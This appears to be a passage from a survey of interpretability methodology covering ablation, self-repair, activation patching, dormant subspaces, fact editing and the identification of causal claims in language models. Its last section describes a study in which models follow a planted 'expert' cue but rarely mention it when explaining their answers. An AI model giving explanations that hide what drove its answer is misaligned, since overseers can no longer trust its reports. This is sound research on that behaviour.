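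Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head added 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but it was incomplete and erratic. For a single head it varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution.

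Part of it involves no other component doing anything differently. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything that remains counts for more. If $S'$ is the new value,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a logit is 15, and removing a head takes away 0.5 but scales up the rest by 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The rescaling hides more than half of the head's effect. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, such rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

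Self-repair can also come from neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Attention heads can also cause self-repair in this way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to the two negative name movers. These heads suppress names that the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

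### Standing opposition in newer models

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the cancelling neurons are the typical case. On their account, ablation releases an opposition that was already present rather than switching on a spare part.

To separate the two possibilities, they removed a signal by degrees. A spare part should stay inactive until the signal is weak enough, while a standing opponent should respond in proportion. They had models from four families judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. They set these neurons to values on a scale $\lambda$, from 1 (the normal value) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later unit $r$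 to the correct answer was close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\mathrm{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.7$, the unit subtracts 0.7 in a normal run and nothing at $\lambda = 0$. An experimenter who compared only those two runs would record a repair of 0.7, although the unit had only stopped subtracting.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair that was checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The difference may come from the intervention, since deletion shortens the residual stream vector and moving a neuron towards the opposite answer does not necessarily do so.

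This is good evidence that much of the apparent self-repair in this task is opposition that was already present before the removal. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position and chose units that promote or suppress words about truth, so their results are weak evidence about how common such opposition is elsewhere.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, whereas unrelated contributions would average zero. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training continued. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed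 roughly in proportion. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so GPT-2 small, the usual subject of work on self-repair, may be a poor guide to newer models.

Even in GPT-2 small, the backup heads are a mixed group. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, re-examined the four that behave most like name movers. Three of them had almost the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers were present, so they contribute alongside the name movers rather than replacing them. Some of the other heads do act as backups. For instance, the effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

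### Redundancy, compensation and rare use

A component that the network uses can produce a null result in at least three ways.

| Reason for the null result | In the intact network | After the ablation | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy learned in training | Several components do the job at once | The others carry on unchanged | Remove them together |
| Compensation within one forward pass | The component has an effect of its own | Later components change their outputs | Remove it and hold the later components at their normal values |
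| Rare use | The component matters on few inputs | Performance falls only on those inputs | Test on those inputs |

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a case of apparent redundancy. Ye trained ten small transformers to sort lists, tested them on longer lists than those in the training data, and identified components that had large gradients but little effect when ablated. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

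Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this divides the loss from removing several components by the average loss from removing one. The networks had about 3.5 such heads each, so the individual results predict a combined loss of roughly 11 points, and the ratio is closer to four. The results also varied widely between networks. In one, single ablations caused an average loss of 9 points and the joint ablation a loss of only 14, while in another the figures were −0.5 and 73.

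A component that the model rarely uses can seem unimportant, mostly because averaging hides its effect. If a head lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 2% of tokens and does nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.01 nats, which is easy to dismiss. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured many heads on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. Li and colleagues' bracket networks are more worrying because the inputs that revealed what the heads do were unlike anything in training.

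In patching experiments, the choice of the second prompt can also make a component that matters appear unimportant. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names in the Mary and John task, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked among the top 26 heads. When they used three different names instead, one of the four ranked second. Swapping the names still leaves one name repeated, so a head that helps detect repetition has little change to respond to.

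### What the remedies cost

**Joint ablation** is the most direct remedy, but there are far too many combinations to try. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of heads that researchers already know about, and scoring every other head $u$ by

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } \mathcal{S} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}.$$

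In the OR gate, with A as the known component, B scores 1 − 0 = 1 and an irrelevant component scores 0. The method needs only two runs per candidate beyond the shared ones. It identified the eight documented backup heads with a score of 0.941, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. The score fell to 0.40 when the starting point was other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

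Starting from a known set of components works for finding backups, but with perfect overdetermination no single ablation would reveal a component to start from. A diagnostic can help by suggesting which components to remove together. For example, researchers could remove all the heads with high prefix-matching scores as a group, even if removing any one of them has no effect.

Joint ablations need matched controls as much as single ones do, but Ye reports no joint ablation of equally many other components from the same layers. The shared shuffles that Kousar and Zia used would be an even better control, because they preserve any alignment between the perturbations. Removing more components does not always do more damage. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, ablating the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it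 by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

Freezing later layers while removing a component isolates its direct effect and prevents compensation, but it also hides the effects the component has through later ones. A previous-token head may write nothing that directly favours the right answer, so its direct effect can be close to zero even though an induction head depends on its output. A component may also have a large direct effect that later layers would always cancel if they weren't frozen.

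A more selective version freezes only the suspected backups. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight documented backup heads at their normal outputs, and the network's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing the eight heads their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. Freezing forces the network into combinations of activations it never normally produces. Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping these disturbances small by avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation.

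Graded measures, such as the logit difference, can detect a partial loss before any answer changes. They take little extra work, but they don't help with a perfect OR gate, where the output doesn't change at all. Researchers can also vary the strength of the intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues did. They point out that the strength of zero and mean ablation varies from prompt to prompt without anyone choosing it. Controlling the strength takes several runs per component and pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

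Researchers who test on unusual inputs have to guess which inputs matter. Each additional set they try also raises the chance of a lucky result, so they need to check their findings on held-out examples of the same kind.

### Null results that count against a mechanism

A null ablation result can refute some mechanism claims, even though hidden redundancy might explain any such result. If removing a head changes nothing, the network does not *need* that head on the inputs tested. The intact network may still *use* the head, with other components compensating when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether researchers should credit the original component or the ones that compensate for it.

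Redundancy is a legitimate defence of the second claim only if it leads to predictions of its own. Someone who proposes a backup should name the components involved and predict that their effect will grow when the original is removed, or that removing both will do more damage than removing matched sets. These predictions can fail, as the first did for three of the four heads that looked most like backup name movers.

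A null result is strong evidence that a network doesn't use a component if it meets four conditions:

1. The ablation really removed the component, and the experiment could have detected an effect of the size that the claim predicts. The faulty program that Huang found would have failed here, because it removed no head completely.
2. The effect stays near zero when researchers hold the suspected backups at their normal outputs.
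3. Removing the component together with all others that score highly on the same diagnostic does no more damage than removing matched sets.
4. All of this holds on the inputs for which the claim says the component matters, including rare ones.

Someone who thinks the removed component matters could still suppose that an unknown backup compensates for its loss, and that this backup differs from the component on every diagnostic. But experiments can't test this idea until someone says how to find the backup.

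Yin and Steinhardt's null result for induction heads and few-shot accuracy in larger models meets some of these conditions. They ablated so many heads that backup induction heads probably don't explain the result, but the function-vector heads they left intact might have compensated for the ablated ones.

Gong and colleagues' method could test whether function-vector heads back up induction heads. Researchers would first remove the function-vector heads, then measure whether removing induction heads does more harm than before, compared with removing random heads from the same layers. They would have to measure the harm in log-probabilities because accuracy might already be near its floor. If the harm did not grow, function-vector heads would no longer be a plausible backup. Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair makes that outcome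 somewhat more likely, but they measured direct effects on ordinary text, not few-shot accuracy.

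## What it shows when an intervention changes the output

When researchers patch or ablate a component and the output changes, they know that the intervention caused the change, because they altered nothing else. But they usually want to know how the network works when nobody intervenes. The altered network may do things that the original never does, and several incompatible accounts of the original may predict the same change.

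### Damage from the replacement value

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, which can itself harm the network's performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component provided about the current input, and only this loss shows how much the network depended on the component. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement value, which may cause later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training.

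Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses whichever constant does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the network's normal output and $M(x \mid Z=a)$ is its output with the component's activation $Z$ fixed at $a$, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid Z=a),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

A constant contains no information about the current input, so replacing an activation with one deletes all the information the activation carried about that input. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete no more than this, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.9 nats and the best constant raises it by 0.1, then spoofing accounts for 0.8 nats of the damage from zero ablation.

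Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the Mary and John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage in a typical ablation may therefore come from spoofing. Resampling does badly even though its values are realistic, because they come from another sentence and give false information about this one. Patching from a matched sentence with different names came much closer to the minimum, with optimal ablation doing 89% as much damage.

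The choice of replacement also affects how good a published circuit looks. Using the older kinds of ablation, Li and Janson found circuits that were smaller than the hand-built Mary and John circuit and whose loss was 84–85% lower. When they used optimal ablation, the loss of the best circuit of the same size was only 29% lower.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, but this constant may fall outside the range of values the component normally takes. When researchers ablate many components at once and train a constant for each, the constants may also push the remaining circuit towards the task in general, which would make the circuit look better than it is.

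### Activations the network never produces

Patching can create unnatural activations even when every value comes from a normal run. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some single-coordinate patches must produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention in language models shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

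Such a shift can be harmless if, for example, the next layer uses only the sign of a value, so changing 0.1 to 3 makes no difference. Grant and colleagues show how a shift can also mislead, using a small network that answers A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. They take two natural inputs of type A and two of type B, and add the average difference between the types to the activations of the B inputs. Taking this average difference is a common way to build a steering vector.

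| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now answers A for both B inputs, so the steering seems to work. For the second input, the steering works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A input. But for the first, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the vector had activated the network's usual way of recognising A.

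Grant and colleagues then move the shifted activations to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The network no longer answers A, and they conclude that the unnatural activations had caused the effect. This check is weaker than it looks because the nearest point is the midpoint between the two natural activations, which is not a natural activation either, and the network doesn't classify it as A.

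An unnatural activation may also cause abnormal outputs only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context value that favours it. The network still answers A for the first shifted input when the context value is below 0.75, but it answers C when the value is between 0.75 and 1, a range in which no unshifted input would get C. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts.

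Grant and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for methods that search for a subspace to patch. During the search, they pull each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that should have the same meaning. In an artificial task, searching with this target instead of the network's answers cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of the search. They stress that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for identifying harmful shifts. Whether a shift matters depends on the claim. For example, using unit 3 is not a problem if the claim is only that the vector can change the answer.

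### A dormant pathway in one direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Unit $h_3$ carries the signal. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

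Now patch from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$, along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$.

1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second.
2. Their components along $v$ are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $4/\sqrt2$.
3. The patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the second run, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, exactly the answer from the first run.

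The patch works perfectly, although it doesn't change $h_3$. It gets the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and affects the output through $h_2$, so patching either one alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLPs of real transformers are likely to contain many such directions. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from the output. They looked for an example in the Mary and John task, using distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. This method trains a direction until patching it changes the answers as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which seemed to play no significant part in the circuit, and in the residual stream just after it.

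| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the name movers' queries | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

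A fall above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The most telling result is that replacing the direction in the MLP had a different effect from replacing the whole MLP. If the MLP normally carried this information, replacing all of its activations should have shifted the output the same way. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, replacing the direction and replacing the whole stream had similar effects, and removing the part of the direction that could not affect the name movers made little difference.

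### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The group includes the inventors of distributed alignment search. They see these directions as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should find them.

They argue mainly that the test also rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the copying network, $h_3$ corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

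But this counterexample depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remaining part spans, which amounts to rescaling that part to length 1. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is $2\times1.6 + 1.8 = 5$. Rescaling therefore removes the problem in this example, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make their case stronger. The misleading direction $v$ also passes the rescaled test, because only one line in this network's activation space can affect its single output. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

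The example network is also too small to show which direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would give $v$ the role of $h_3$. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, so it would no longer describe the network's actual parts.

Wu and colleagues also read the GPT-2 results differently. They often see 85% of answers change as predicted, so they take a rate of 4.2% to mean that the search found nothing. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This can happen when the difference is already close to zero, but the average in this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with an effect this large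 could together reverse the answer.

Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. In it, Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that changes "Paris" to "Rome" for one pair may only implement the rule "give the other prompt's answer".

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction changed about 70% of answers as predicted. They found almost none of it in the MLPs. Both groups would accept that the MLP direction can influence the answer. There is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use that direction, because patching the whole MLP doesn't shift the answer the expected way. Researchers who patch a subspace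 can run the same check with little extra compute.

### Corruption, measure and strength

The result of a patching experiment also depends on choices that researchers often treat as technical details. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the effect can change which components seem important.

Li and Janson give an example from causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. Researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", usually by adding random noise to its token vectors. They then restore one part of the network at a time and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant instead of noise.

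| Attention layers restored at the last token | Recovery with noise | Recovery with a trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best group of five | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15–23 (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The noise makes most layers seem to matter slightly, while the constant makes a few seem to matter a lot and most not at all. The noise also leaves more of the subject intact, lowering the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, compared with 8.7% for the constant. The comparison somewhat favours the constant because Li and Janson trained it to maximise recovery. This helps explain the constant's higher peak, but not its lower values in layers 15–23.

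The strength of the intervention can matter even more. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, reduced a hidden layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. In each test, Asiaee swapped some activations between the runs on two images, made the matching swap in the other network, and compared the networks' answers. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. In a separate comparison, measuring agreement by answers or by probabilities made no detectable difference at swap rates up to 20%, but at 50% the score was 0.674 for answers and 0.578 for probabilities.

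These scores are all correct, because each describes a different set of tests. But it would be a mistake to report that "the network is 99% faithful" without mentioning that the swaps were mild.

### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing partly to choose where to edit a fact. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix $W$ of one MLP to

$$W' = W + ab^\top.$$

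For a hidden activation $x$, this adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the MLP's output. The researchers choose $b$ to make the extra term large when the subject appears, and $a$ to make it favour the new answer.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing, which is used to locate where a model stores a fact, did not predict the best layer to edit. The editing method ROME also works in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

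Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Like a ROME edit, a patch along one direction adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, in an amount that depends on the hidden activation, so an edit can activate a dormant pathway in the same way a patch can. They constructed a one-direction intervention to imitate each ROME edit and found a close match across many middle layers of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, every score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

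An edit can change a model's answer even when it is made in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose a model looks up the Eiffel Tower's city in layer 10, and later layers only pass the answer on. An edit to layer 15 that adds "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up will change the answer, although layer 15 never stored the fact. The result of Hase and colleagues refutes the inference that a layer is the best place to edit because tracing peaks there. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence for where a fact was stored.

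It does not refute the narrower claim that restoring a layer brings back the answer after a particular corruption, which is what tracing measures. It also does not show that facts have no location. Tracing may still be a poor guide to location for other reasons, including its sensitivity to the kind of corruption.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even if every intervention used natural activations and a sensible measure, more than one explanation might fit all the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

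They first tested every part of the network that could connect the inputs to the output, removing everything else each time, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Take a neuron that adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. The rest of the circuit rules out some combinations of interpretations, but many remain possible.

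They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two and found perfect matches to neurons for both, 159 in total. Every match passed all the interchange interventions, the test that came closest to establishing a mechanistic role.

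Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 with the method that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

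The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit can have useless parts and still be perfectly accurate, so a circuit and the same circuit with an idle neuron count as two. Wang and colleagues' minimality test would remove many of these. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because Méloux and colleagues had already left out those that a broader match included. XOR has only four different inputs, though, so few interventions could separate two explanations. Language has far more inputs, but nobody has shown that this reduces the number of surviving explanations.

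Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that different explanations can pass the same tests. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But it isn't enough to support the claim that a particular neuron computes OR, because under another explanation that passes the same tests, the neuron may compute AND.

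Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, that an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. This would rule out explanations that only reproduce the outputs, but the 159 matches already follow the network's intermediate states under intervention. Matching intermediate steps therefore doesn't single out one explanation unless researchers also restrict how they translate activations into the explanation's terms.

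### Claims and identification assumptions

Several proposals from 2026 try to make positive results easier to interpret. Joshi and colleagues, who match claims to the rungs of Pearl's ladder, say researchers should also state the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know, and ask whether their evidence can determine it. If several hypotheses would produce the same evidence, the experiment identifies only the group, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. The 159 matches in the XOR network form such a class.

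Different evidence can divide the class of explanations further. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Their example from language models is separating sentiment from topic. If the two always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples can separate them, however large the model or dataset. Researchers can use this framework to identify which evidence is missing, but not to determine which assumptions hold in a particular language model or how many explanations remain in the class.

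Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state such assumptions openly, as economists do. Authors would say whether their claim is causal, how the evidence identifies the cause, and what they assume. They would also test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

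- The components studied account for all the causal routes to the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a dormant route.
- The measure reflects the property that the claim is about.

Makelov and colleagues' results show how the second can fail, and the disagreement over the 4.2% is partly about the third.

Lin and Liu support their case with two audits. In the first, a single coder checked ten papers and found no section devoted to these assumptions and no full test of any of them, although six papers discussed assumptions in part. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known whether the full papers had one. They agreed on the question about assumptions only 57% of the time.

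The smaller audit also seems too harsh in places. It records no test by Wang and colleagues that could have refuted their assumptions, although they reported that the Mary and John circuit failed the hardest version of their completeness test.

Disclosure is useful regardless of these counts because it gives critics a definite assumption to test. But the assumption that a patch activates no dormant route may still be false, and large models have too many possible routes for anyone to check them all.

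### Guarantees for intervention scores

Asiaee addresses a narrower problem. Researchers usually report the average score from a few thousand interventions, often after looking at the results along the way and deciding whether to continue. Suppose each test gives a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is the true average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If researchers fix the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the observed average $\hat\theta$ satisfies

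$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 tests. The guarantee fails if researchers keep checking and stop when the result looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, ranges that hold at every number of tests simultaneously, so researchers can stop at any time. In many of the experiments, a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple version.

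With this method, researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They weight those results down in proportion to the oversampling, so the average still describes the original set of interventions. The method can also correct for choosing the best of many circuits.

Asiaee applied this to circuits for the Mary and John task. Restoring 13 heads from the clean run recovered an average of 97.2% of the clean behaviour, and 102 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. Restoring only three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests were enough to certify the same minimum.

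A high recovery score for three heads doesn't mean that the other ten are unnecessary, even if the score is precise, because the name movers' clean outputs already contain the results of the earlier heads' work. Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates a stated quantity but cannot establish that the quantity captures the network's mechanism.

### A control for the variable itself

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks for a further control whenever researchers claim that a network uses a particular variable. The control should follow the same procedure as the real intervention, but with the variable's identity removed. Only the part of the intervention's effect that exceeds the control's effect counts as evidence.

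The paper uses a multiple-choice question with a sentence claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the cue when they later explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

In the most promising case, a direction in one model's activations predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening on it changed the model's output more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted another direction in the same way, intervening on that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The fitting procedure apparently finds directions the model is sensitive to, whether or not they represent the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes that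 causal use of the cue is "not established", which leaves open that the model uses it in some other way.

A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, so the size of the change may explain the result. The experiment also changed which option the cue named together with whether the cue agreed with the model's answer, so a control that removes both cannot show which of them the model used.
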